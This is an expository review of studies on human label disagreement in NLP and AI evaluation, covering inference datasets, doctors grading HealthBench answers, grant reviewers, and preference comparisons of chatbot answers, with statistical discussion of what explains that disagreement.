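| Gap in the guidelines | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, a Mughal prime minister | Jahangir was a Mughal prime minister | 24 / 45 / 31 |
| Judges' habits | Something sounds convincing in the mouths of white townsfolk | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing | 68 / 27 / 5 |

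The prime minister item depends on whether both sentences must mean the same prime minister. A rule could settle that. In the townsfolk item, many judges seem to have noticed that the sentences share most of their words and missed that the premise never says whose opinion it is. Someone who thinks disagreement is mostly error could fairly claim both cases. Among the 450 items with 100 labels, about two-thirds of the causes that Jiang and de Marneffe marked concerned uncertain meaning, a fifth concerned the guidelines, and the rest concerned habits. The commonest causes were inferences that are likely but not certain, on 165 items, and the meanings of particular words, on 124. Formal structure, such as negation and words like "most", seems to matter much less, and explains only a few percent of the variation in Choi (2026), *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*

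Ordinary readers don't always disagree about an ambiguity that a linguist can see. In one item, 82 of 100 judges accepted that if technological advances come in waves, then advances in electronics do too.

Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that the same spread of judgments can mean different things. In the Sir James example, all the judges may think he probably agrees but differ over whether "probably" is enough. In the prime minister example, each judge may be quite sure of the answer under his own reading. A system trained to output "63% likely" would describe the first situation reasonably well but misdescribe the second.

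The linguists were still guessing at other people's reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked the judges themselves. Forty-eight native English speakers labeled 122 items and explained every label, producing a dataset called LiveNLI with 1,415 explanations and at least ten judges per item. Uncertain inferences and word meanings again came up most often. But when the researchers classified the items using the judges' explanations, their classification agreed poorly with the linguists' earlier one (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30).

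The explanations also showed that judges sometimes disagreed because they were answering different questions about the same sentence, a cause the linguists hadn't listed. This happened on 28 of the 122 items. In one, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically palatable, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. Some judges asked whether his following is large, and one objected that "most pundits" could be two out of three. Others took the large following for granted and asked whether air strikes were the reason for it.

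Agreement can hide differences too. On about 13% of items, people chose the same label for quite different reasons. In one example, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One judge called this a contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, and another because a person who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. If the speaker went on to complain about the heat, the second judge would have to reconsider, but the first might not.

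In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), judges could choose several labels and were encouraged to do so if they felt uncertain, but 83% of responses contained just one. This makes widespread random guessing unlikely. People may still change their answers over time. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, participants changed about 27% of their inference labels after two weeks. Perhaps many readers notice only one reading at a time, and not always the same one.

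### Replacing the sentence with a picture

A photograph usually contains more information than its caption, so it might settle some of these questions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 items that had image captions as premises and "neither" as the official label. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph.

Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. Average entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54, which could be chance. A picture can show what the caption left out, but it also adds details that people can interpret differently. Some of these changes would presumably have occurred without pictures, because people often change their labels on a second reading. With five judges, one changed label is enough to end unanimity on an item.

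Judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. On captions, confidence averaged 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two, and the figures for photographs were nearly the same. People on both sides of a split were therefore fairly confident, which fits competing readings better than guesswork. The researchers compared the explanations on the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of 850 cases, a person kept the same label but gave a new reason for it.

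### Whether this excuses careless work

Treating every verdict as a perspective lets an organiser avoid admitting that the instructions were bad or that a judge wasn't paying attention. Cabitza and colleagues concede that some divergent labels may come from error, inattention or negligence, and they describe how to separate these from subjectivity as an open problem. Even attentive people can disagree on a question with one right answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task in which judges disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct.

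Screening helps with plain carelessness. Nie and colleagues required candidates to pass a test of five easy items, then mixed more easy items into the work. About 40% of candidates failed the test for the inference task. Aroyo and Welty set aside the least clear sentences and look for judges who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other individual. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers. But a lone judge who sees what everyone else has missed could show much the same pattern of disagreement, and in the retinal study the majority did miss real disease.

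Explanations offer a better check because a researcher can examine a judge's reason instead of counting how many judges agree. Jiang and colleagues had planned to catch careless judges with 12 items on which the original five judges had all agreed. In one item, the premise was that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis was that thousands of people come to see them. The original judges all chose "neither". Some of the new judges chose "true", because museums attract crowds and couldn't stay open otherwise. Their reason is sensible, especially as the instructions asked whether the statement was "most likely" to be true, but a check based only on the official label would have penalised them.

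In the whole dataset, the explanations revealed only six responses in which someone had misread the sentences. The true number may be higher, since people can invent a plausible reason for a hasty choice. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a stricter test, in which judges later reviewed their own reasons, and rejected about one label in seven. Explanations also take time to write and read, although a developer may not need many. In LiveNLI, the variety of words levelled off after about five explanations per label.

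## The view that disagreement is mostly specific to the single item

On the third view, disagreement depends mostly on the single item, so knowing the judges, the task and the subject does little to predict it. By contrast, if disagreement is mostly error, careless judges and hard tasks should produce most of it, and if it mostly reflects values, divisive subjects should. Two doctors may agree about nineteen AI answers in a row, then split on the twentieth because it tells a patient to get help "soon", which one of them takes to mean today and the other this week. Nobody who knew the doctors, the specialty and the question on the form would have expected them to disagree about that answer.

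Satya Borgohain and Roy Mariathas trace this view to medical education in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In 1978 Arthur Elstein and colleagues reported that a doctor's performance on one case doesn't predict performance on the next, which educators call case specificity. Norman and colleagues later studied 6,342 medical students and found that about 80% of the error variance was at the level of the individual item. Much of this is what the book *Noise* calls pattern noise.

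"Specific to the item" can mean two things, though. The item may divide almost any panel, as the sentence about the parachute probably would, or one judge may react oddly to it, in which case replacing that judge would end the disagreement. Only the first kind of item is worth flagging, because the next panel will split on it too.

### Doctors checking AI health answers

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 doctors made against 34 written criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI health answers. They counted each combination of conversation, answer and criterion as one case. Of the 29,511 cases, 94.1% had exactly two doctors. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases. They gave a pass in 77% of judgments, so they would have split on about 35% of cases by chance alone, and kappa is a little under 0.4.

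The analysis began with the labels themselves:

label = overall average + doctor effect + criterion effect + remainder

Differences in doctors' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remaining 81.8%, the paper's best-known number, as pattern noise plus occasion noise. That can't be quite right, because the model has no term for the case. Even if the doctors had agreed on every case, the remainder would still be large, since some answers meet a criterion and others don't.

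The split rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the remainder is disagreement. A split pair of labels, one 0 and one 1, has a variance of one half, so if pairs of doctors split 22% of the time, the average variance within a case is 0.11. Strictness accounts for about 0.004 of that. Disagreement about the case itself accounts for the other 0.106, and the whole remainder is 0.148. So roughly 70% of the remainder comes from doctors disagreeing about the same case, and the other 30% from real differences between cases.

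A second model tested what predicts a split. The criterion the doctors were applying, one of 34, explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the measure and the statistical model. Medical specialty explained almost nothing. An AI model sorted the conversations into 26 specialties, and doctors split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine. None of the 300 possible pairs of specialties differed reliably. Removing the votes of seven doctors whose grading stood out lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria that call for a value judgment drew somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but this distinction, combined with criterion length and answer length, explained about 1% of the variation.

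The quality of the answer mattered more. Doctors tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on borderline ones. This is partly circular, because the same votes are used to measure both quality and disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case in question and judged quality from other votes, the relationship remained but explained only 3% of the variance.

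### Missing information

The most useful result concerns 711 conversations. In a separate exercise, doctors had agreed on whether each one involved uncertainty, and what kind. Some used ambiguous wording or lacked information that the user could have supplied. In others, the facts were clear but medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Doctors split |
|---|---|---|
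| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed no more about questions that medicine can't answer than about those it can. Perhaps they recognise when a question is open and agree that a good answer should say so. The data are consistent with a modest effect in either direction, since the plausible range for the odds runs from 18% lower to 25% higher. Missing context, by contrast, more than doubled the split rate. Another set of tags shows the same pattern, with doctors splitting on 35.3% of cases where the conversation didn't give enough context and 25.8% where it did.

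However, the comparison didn't hold the criterion fixed. Of HealthBench's seven groups of cases, those about whether an AI system should seek more context had the highest split rate, at 30.0%, and those about hedging had the lowest, at 19.2%. Conversations with missing context may be graded on the criteria that doctors find hardest to apply. Testing whether the missing information itself causes the disagreement would require supplying it and checking whether doctors then disagree less.

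Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, did this with ordinary chatbot requests. The better answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, may depend on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. The researchers had AI models write follow-up questions and plausible replies for 1,881 such requests. People then compared two answers to the same request. Some of them saw the follow-up replies and some did not. Three people judged each comparison, giving 2,700 ratings in total.

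Context raised agreement between people by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and only some of these gains were statistically significant. AI judges gained between 3 and 10 points. The human gain may not be due entirely to the information, because people who saw the context had to check each answer against every follow-up reply before choosing between them, and a checklist can make judges more consistent by itself.

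Context helps, but in this experiment it helped much less than the 15-point HealthBench gap would suggest. It also has to be the right context, since Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters disagreed more when given a whole paragraph. A reply about blood pressure, unlike a general paragraph, removes one specific doubt about what the user needs.

### Grant reviewers

Grant applications are much longer than chatbot answers, and the people who score them are choosing which research to fund. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders from 2013 to 2024. They published their predictions and methods before the analysis. After exclusions, mostly of applications with fewer than two reviews of the same type, 89,284 reviews remained, in which 3,974 reviewers scored 24,690 applications on a scale from 1 to 7.

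They gave each review a disagreement score:

disagreement = |reviewer's score − average score for that application|

If three reviewers give an application 4, 5 and 6, the average is 5 and their disagreement scores are 1, 0 and 1. Across all the reviews, the average disagreement score was 0.57. The researchers then divided up the variation in these scores.

| Source of variation in disagreement | Share |
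|---|---|
| The reviewer | 3.1% |
| The application | 24.1% |
| The funding programme | 0.5% |
| The funder | 17.0% |
| Remainder | 55.2% |

The funder's share is mostly an artifact of one of the four funders, the Kavli Trust, which used only twelve reviewers. They disagreed far more than the other funders' reviewers did. Without the Kavli Trust, the share falls from 17.0% to 0.5%.

Four of the 15 predictions held up. Panels with more reviewers of the same gender disagreed about 2% less, and reviewers with a duty to read in depth disagreed about 6% less. Disagreement was about 13% higher in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences. The largest effect was the opposite of what was predicted, with reviews by specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic showing about 15% more disagreement than other reviews. Specialists may notice more to argue about, or funders may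 send them the most complex applications.

Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement is largely specific to the application and that training reviewers won't reduce it much. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because their measure of disagreement guarantees a lot of unexplained variation. The reviewer who gave a 5 between a 4 and a 6 has a disagreement score of 0 only because the 5 fell in the middle. If every application were equally divisive, every reviewer were equally reliable, and scores were scattered around the average in a bell curve, disagreement scores averaging 0.57 would have a standard deviation of about 0.43. The actual figure was 0.47. Most of the variation in the table is therefore about what chance would produce, and no fact about reviewers or applications could explain it.

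Two other results are better evidence for the sceptical view. When the researchers rescaled every reviewer's scores to remove general strictness and leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the four funders, so differences between applications account for less than a third of the variation in individual scores. Since strictness contributes so little, most of the rest must come from reviewers reacting differently to the same application, or from the same reviewer scoring differently on different days.

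The data can't show why reviewers react differently. An application may be vague, so each reviewer fills the gaps differently, or it may be clear but appeal to some tastes more than others. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria, worked examples and more time per review. These suggestions are sensible, but the study didn't test them.

### The logic of a sentence

Doctors and grant reviewers consider many things at once. The ChaosNLI inference task is much simpler, so a property that explains disagreement should be easier to find there. Choi tested one that a computer can identify from the sentence without using any votes.

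The property concerns words such as "no", "every", "most" and "only". If some dogs bark, some animals bark, because replacing "dogs" with a broader word keeps the sentence true. But if no dogs bark, it doesn't follow that no animals bark. Readers who rely on a quick sense that the broader sentence describes the same situation will get the second case wrong, while careful readers won't, so readers would probably disagree more often about such cases.

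Choi's program sorted the 3,113 items by whether the hypothesis contained such a word. The items with one had somewhat higher entropy. But the four classes of sentence explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation, and a model with 20 features, including counts of negations and quantifiers in both sentences, explained 5.0%. When used to pick out the items with above-average disagreement, the model reached an AUC of 0.606.

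For example, one premise states that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some are very unhelpful. The hypothesis contains none of the troublesome words, yet judges split 25, 49 and 26 between "follows", "neither" and "contradicts". Another hypothesis, "I discovered what nothing was when I moved out there", looks logically tricky, but 80 of 100 judges agreed that it followed from the premise. Other researchers had collected and classified the reasons judges gave for their labels, and these were also much the same for sentences with and without the troublesome words. If the logic were confusing judges, more of them should have mentioned it.

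The source of the sentences mattered much more than the troublesome words. Items based on image captions had about 0.25 bits less entropy than items from more varied texts, while the troublesome words made a difference of about 0.03 bits once Choi adjusted for source. A broad property can therefore matter even when a more precise one, with a better theory behind it, hardly does. All these figures come from items on which the original five judges had already disagreed, and leaving out the easy items removes much of the variation that could be used to predict disagreement.

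### Why a small share of variance can still be useful

Each property explains a few percent of the variance. This doesn't show that the properties have little practical value, although the studies commonly conclude that it does.

Suppose a developer has two equally large groups of cases. Doctors split on 5% of the cases in one group and 40% of those in the other, so the overall rate is 22.5%, as in HealthBench. The developer knows which group every case belongs to, and nothing else affects the risk. For a yes-or-no outcome, the share of variance explained is the variance of the risks divided by the largest variance they could have, a formula that *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* gives for the risk of disease:

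variance explained = variance of the risks / (K × (1 − K))

K is the overall rate. Each group's risk is 0.175 away from the average, so the variance of the risks is 0.175², or 0.031. The denominator is 0.225 × 0.775, or 0.174. Knowing the groups perfectly therefore explains only about 18% of the variance.

The AUC is also modest, at 0.75. The riskier group contains 89% of the contested cases and 39% of the uncontested ones. If the developer picks one case of each sort at random, the contested case comes from the riskier group and the uncontested one from the safer group 54% of the time. Another 41% of the time, both come from the same group and the developer has to guess, so half of that 41% is added to the 54% to get the AUC. Even with this AUC, a developer who gave extra review only to the riskier group would cover 89% of the contested cases with half the work.

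Perfectly accurate risk estimates can score even worse. Van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 patients in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, giving each an exactly correct risk of illness. When the risks followed a bell curve, they explained about 8% of the variance in who fell ill, with an AUC of 0.67. When the risks ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, they explained 33%, with an AUC of 0.83, although they were no more accurate.

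Most HealthBench cases had only two doctors, which also limits how predictable disagreement can be. If the two vote independently, they will disagree at most half the time, even on the most ambiguous case. Given the overall disagreement rate of 22.5%, disagreement would be most predictable if doctors split half the time on 45% of cases and never on the rest. Even then, knowing exactly which cases were ambiguous would explain only about 35% of the variance in disagreement.

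Raters split on 28% of conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing and 13% of the others, which is enough of a difference to produce the 3.4% of variance that Borgohain and Mariathas report. Conversations with these problems make up 40% of the tagged cases but 59% of the contested ones. The problems are far from a reliable sign of disagreement, but a developer who could recheck only 40% of the cases would do better to choose these conversations than to choose at random.

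This defence doesn't apply to every weak predictor. Split rates of 21% in family medicine and 24% in emergency medicine are too close to help anyone choose what to recheck. The defence also does little to justify Choi's features. Each ChaosNLI item has 100 votes, so its entropy is known quite precisely, and a model that captured what divides readers could in principle explain nearly all of the variation, not just 5%. Models trained on the text itself do somewhat better in other tasks. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reports correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual spread of ratings for offensive language.

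### What the unexplained part contains

No doctor in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so the unexplained part could be lasting differences of opinion or passing inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained part, based on a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists matched their own earlier diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that hasn't spread beyond the milk duct. They matched it only 53% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous.

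Clearer rules seem to help, though some inconsistency remains even with a numerical rule. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes pathologists who read 15 samples on two consecutive days and judged whether at least a given share of tumour cells carried a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. They changed 4.1% of their verdicts when the cutoff was 1% of cells and 8.6% when it was 50%.

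Inconsistency also depends on the item. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons considered the same 19 test cases on two occasions. Fewer than 10% of the answers changed on two cases, 20% to 29% changed on eight, and more than 40% changed on one. The surgeons also disagreed with each other on most of these cases, while more than 95% of them agreed on eight of nine control cases. A case that leaves a surgeon undecided from one occasion to the next probably also divides a panel, so a surgeon's inconsistency over time may not be random across items.

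AI judges provide another way to check whether some items cause disagreement regardless of who judges them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels of AI judges and people in 14 studies. The AI judges disagreed with people mostly on the texts that divided people, and they also disagreed with each other more on those texts. Fatigue, haste and contact with the human judges can't explain the AI judges' disagreement, so part of the difficulty must lie in the text or the instructions. But the AI judges learned from human writing and may have picked up some of the same differences of interpretation.

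Elsewhere, lasting differences between people seem more important. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), judges compared pairs of AI answers on five-point scales. When judges rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But the correlation between different judges' ratings of meaning was 0.445, so most judges apparently had stable views that others didn't share.

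*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports almost the opposite. Two people scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, and each person's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's new scores (0.678) than with their own earlier ones. Much of their original disagreement therefore did not reflect a lasting difference between them. However, the researchers had deliberately included texts with large initial disagreements, some of which would have shrunk by chance on any second attempt.

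In a small team, disagreement can depend heavily on who is judging. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five people worked in different combinations, under the same guidelines, to find arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches. The combination of people explained most of this variation, and the content of the batches explained little. Case specificity doesn't always hold in medicine either. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* found that the ratings medical students received in clinics depended mainly on which supervisor rated them, and hardly at all on which patient they saw. It is unclear from the study whether some supervisors were stricter in general or reacted differently to particular students.

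A reaction that looks specific to one judge and one item may also follow a pattern that nobody has modelled. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four collections of ratings of harmful language. In one of them, hateful words affected older judges' ratings more than younger judges' ratings. A model with only separate terms for age and wording would leave this effect in the remainder. But the patterns varied considerably between the collections, so a developer couldn't safely assume that one would hold for a new task.

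Other disagreements look specific to the item only because the instructions omit a rule. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) gives the example of a sentence praising a product, "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive." Judges can agree that it appeals to both performance and perceived quality, yet choose different labels because they are allowed only one and have no rule for which takes priority. A rule for such ties would settle the label for every sentence of this kind. The paper also found that disagreement over a single criterion often arose because its wording left judges to guess what the experts who wrote it meant.

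Clearer wording can also increase agreement among AI judges without bringing them closer to human judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that finds the criteria on which AI judges disagree most and has a model rewrite them more clearly. The researchers applied it to three datasets, including the 34 HealthBench criteria. Afterwards, the AI judges agreed with each other more often, but they agreed with people no more than before.

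## Open-ended requests and response style

Judges seem likely to disagree more often about requests with many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time, than about questions with only one, such as "What is the capital of France?" If they do, much of the data used to train and test chatbots is affected. Malaviya and colleagues had an AI model sort 3,580 requests from five standard collections, and it labeled 76% of them open-ended and 27% closed-ended, with some requests getting both labels.

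Few studies have tested the expectation by giving the same judges both kinds of request. More often, researchers have studied pairs of answers that people disagreed about and tried to work out why.

### What contested pairs look like

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments for two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers and marked one answer as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

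A pair counted as diverging if judges preferred different answers and at least one judge's preference was significant. Judges diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. But HelpSteer2 had more pairs with significant preferences on both sides, at 15% compared with 11% for MultiPref. In most of the diverging MultiPref pairs, only one side had a significant preference.

To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each collection, and they could assign more than one cause to a pair.

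| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
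| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to the requests it contains, since MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. With samples this small, a figure like 44% could easily be off by ten points or more. The three coders agreed moderately well on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of verbosity from MultiPref, in which a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer worked through numbered factors, such as style, in 356 words. The second said in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. A judge who imagines someone about to spend a lot of money may want the factors, while one who imagines a passing question may find them tedious.

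A HelpSteer2 user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," referring to a database program. In one answer, the assistant introduced itself in the first person as robust and scalable. In the other, it printed the symbol that the program shows when it is ready for a command, and asked what to do next. Both are fair readings of "pretend", and the researchers attributed the disagreement to underspecification. But the person asking about necklaces didn't say how much detail they wanted either, so it is hard to separate disagreements about style from those caused by missing information.

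Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not judges' mistakes. But some disagreements in the error category may come from judges missing an error. In one pair, an answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, for a different mathematical problem. A judge who knows the method would presumably mark that answer down, but one who doesn't might not.

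### Causes counted only where judges split

The researchers looked for causes of disagreement only in pairs of answers that had divided the judges. This shows what those pairs have in common, but it can't show that any of those features makes disagreement more likely. For example, answers to the same request often differ in length, and they may differ just as often when all the judges agree.

Suppose judges disagree on 400 of 1,000 pairs, and one answer is much longer than the other in 160 of those 400 (invented numbers, but close to MultiPref's). Whether large length differences are linked to disagreement depends on how often they also occur in the 600 pairs on which judges agreed.

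| Agreed pairs with a large length difference (invented) | Split rate when lengths differ | Split rate when lengths are similar |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 600 | 160 of 220 (73%) | 240 of 780 (31%) |
| 240 of 600 | 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| 360 of 600 | 160 of 520 (31%) | 240 of 480 (50%) |

A length difference strongly predicts disagreement in the top row, has no predictive value in the middle row, and predicts agreement in the bottom row, perhaps because everyone dislikes padding. Verbosity appears in 40% of contested pairs in all three rows, so that figure alone can't show whether a length difference predicts disagreement.

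To tell these cases apart, coders would have to examine a random mix of contested and agreed pairs without knowing how judges voted. They would have to record features that can occur in either kind of pair, such as one answer being twice as long as the other, rather than "disagreement about length", which occurs only where judges disagreed. Even then, the longer answer might also contain more facts or more mistakes. A stronger test would shorten one answer while keeping its content, then have judges compare each version with the same competing answer.

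The same gap appears in a later part of the study, which used a model trained to predict how much an answer will divide people. The model ranked the requests in WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real conversations, and the researchers read the 50 it ranked most divisive. For 21 of them, some AI systems complied and others refused, and 8 were underspecified. The researchers didn't count how often either feature occurs in the rest of WildBench.

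The three requests at the bottom of the ranking ask how governments could encourage walkable cities, what an unhappy university student should do, and how mining engineering relates to renewable energy. All three have many good answers, so the ranking does not support the idea that open-endedness alone divides judges. However, the ranking consists of a model's predictions, not people's votes.

### Firm tastes or close calls

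de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, did compare agreed and contested verdicts. They had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs on a screen that blurred all the text except what lay under the mouse pointer, so they could follow what each person read. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. After each choice, the judges picked a reason from a list that included "more helpful", "more accurate" and "more concise". The association between these reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the study doesn't establish that choosing on length, or on anything else in the list, goes with disagreement.

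Judges who disagreed with each other were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers than judges who agreed, and they read about 7% more slowly. That looks more like hesitation over a close call than conflicting firm preferences. Skimming probably didn't cause the disagreement, because both groups read about the same amount of the text.

Some preferences between answers may not reflect firm tastes, because people don't always make the same choice again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The 68% figure may not apply to ordinary requests, because the sample was small and the task concerned answers that drew on a user's stored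 history.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that recorded choices often express no real preference at all. If so, developers should check whether judges have stable preferences before building reward models for individual tastes. The pairs in which both sides felt strongly are the best candidates for real differences in taste, while many of the others may be close calls.

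### The same judges asked different questions

A cleaner way to study open-endedness is to keep the judges and the items fixed and change only the question. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals to rate AI-made images, videos, web pages and apps on how well they followed the request, how usable they were, and how attractive they looked. The professionals consistently agreed more about whether an output followed the request than about its looks. One reviewer called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheaply made.

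Differences between judges or materials can't explain this result. The outputs may have varied more in how well they followed the request than in how attractive they were, which could explain it, but the reviewers' comments suggest that this isn't the only reason. Reviewers tended to agree on failures such as unreadable text, and relied more on taste when ranking competent outputs.

Literary judgments show a similar gap. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing compared pairs of excerpts. They agreed more on which excerpt was more faithful to an author's style (kappa 0.58) than on which was better written (0.41), perhaps because they could check the excerpts against the author's own work. General readers barely agreed on either question (0.10 and 0.08), so a more definite criterion seems to help only judges who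 know how to apply it.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes three readers who marked 30 Korean essays and agreed more on the total score than on natural phrasing or creativity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because independent errors partly cancel out when several marks are added together. Totals would therefore tend to be more consistent even if the readers disagreed equally about every part.

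*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark covering 44 occupations, offers a larger but rougher comparison. Experts compared work by an AI model with work by a human professional and chose the better one or called a tie. They described 89% of the requests as well-specified, yet two experts agreed only 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Experts choosing at random would score at least 50%, so chance-corrected agreement is at most about 0.42.

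*MKA* (2026) applies the same agreement formula to professional tasks, but its judges decided whether the work met specific pass-or-fail criteria. They agreed 99.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.996. The tasks and judges were different, and the researchers deliberately selected factual, quantitative and structural criteria, on which people are likely to agree. The contrast still shows that judges don't have to disagree about complex professional work. For example, experts can agree that a spreadsheet includes the right total even if they disagree about whether it is better than another spreadsheet.

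Breaking quality into parts doesn't guarantee agreement, though. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), three people gave yes-or-no verdicts on the coherence, realism and plot completion of 50 pieces of creative text, and the average kappa was only about 0.22. The paper finds a coherent signal because each person matched the majority vote 75% to 87% of the time. But each person's vote counts toward the majority, and a person is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with them, so three people tossing coins would each match the majority 75% of the time.

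Published agreement figures often can't show whether disagreement varies by task type, because the builders of a dataset may have already filtered it out. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report nearly identical weighted kappas of 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.897 for code. But they kept only the three verdicts on each item that agreed best, then discarded items on which even those three were far apart. They also used different groups of judges for different subjects. For the older HelpSteer2 collection, they report a kappa of 0.878 after similar filtering, while Zhang and colleagues computed 0.389 from unfiltered scores. These figures come from different rating exercises, but filtering probably accounts for much of the gap.

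Benchmark builders also drop whole task types. *CreativityPrism* (2025) used a creativity test with seven kinds of question but left out story writing and "just suppose" questions because the judges found them very subjective. It also left out the test's originality score because kappa was below 0.4. These omissions make the benchmark more reliable, but anyone who surveys the remaining tasks will underestimate how much people disagree about creative work.

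### Three things called open-endedness

Researchers call a task open-ended when it has many acceptable answers, leaves out what the user wants, or has vague criteria. These properties don't always occur together, and they need different remedies.

A request for a metaphor about time needs no further information and has many good answers. There is little evidence that having many good answers by itself makes judges disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and their verdicts often varied widely. But the study had no closed-ended requests for comparison. The judges could also express strong or weak preferences, so some of the variation may come from people who preferred the same answer more or less strongly.

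Near ties may explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the same study, 25 AI models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all fell into two groups, one built on "time is a river" and a smaller one on "time is a weaver". A judge comparing two such similar metaphors has little basis for preferring either. *GDPval* is consistent with this explanation, since experts agreed most about the weaker AI models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

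If judges disagree because two answers are nearly tied, adding more judges will only measure the tie more precisely. It makes more sense to let judges say that both answers are good, or to ask whether each answer is good enough instead of which is better. An AI judge may not recognise a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested one that picked a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed on the better answer. It also picked a winner in 43% of the pairs that most people had called a tie.

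"What is the best team in the league?" is different, because it may have only one or two good answers once the user names the league and explains what "best" means. The evidence is better for questions like this. Doctors in the HealthBench data disagreed about twice as often when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and that comparison included the cases on which they agreed. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, context raised agreement by 3 to 9 percentage points when the AI models also saw it before answering, though only the largest gain was statistically significant. Agreement was low without context. Between 68% and 74% of verdicts matched the majority, while coin tossing would give about 75%, or somewhat less if people sometimes called a tie.

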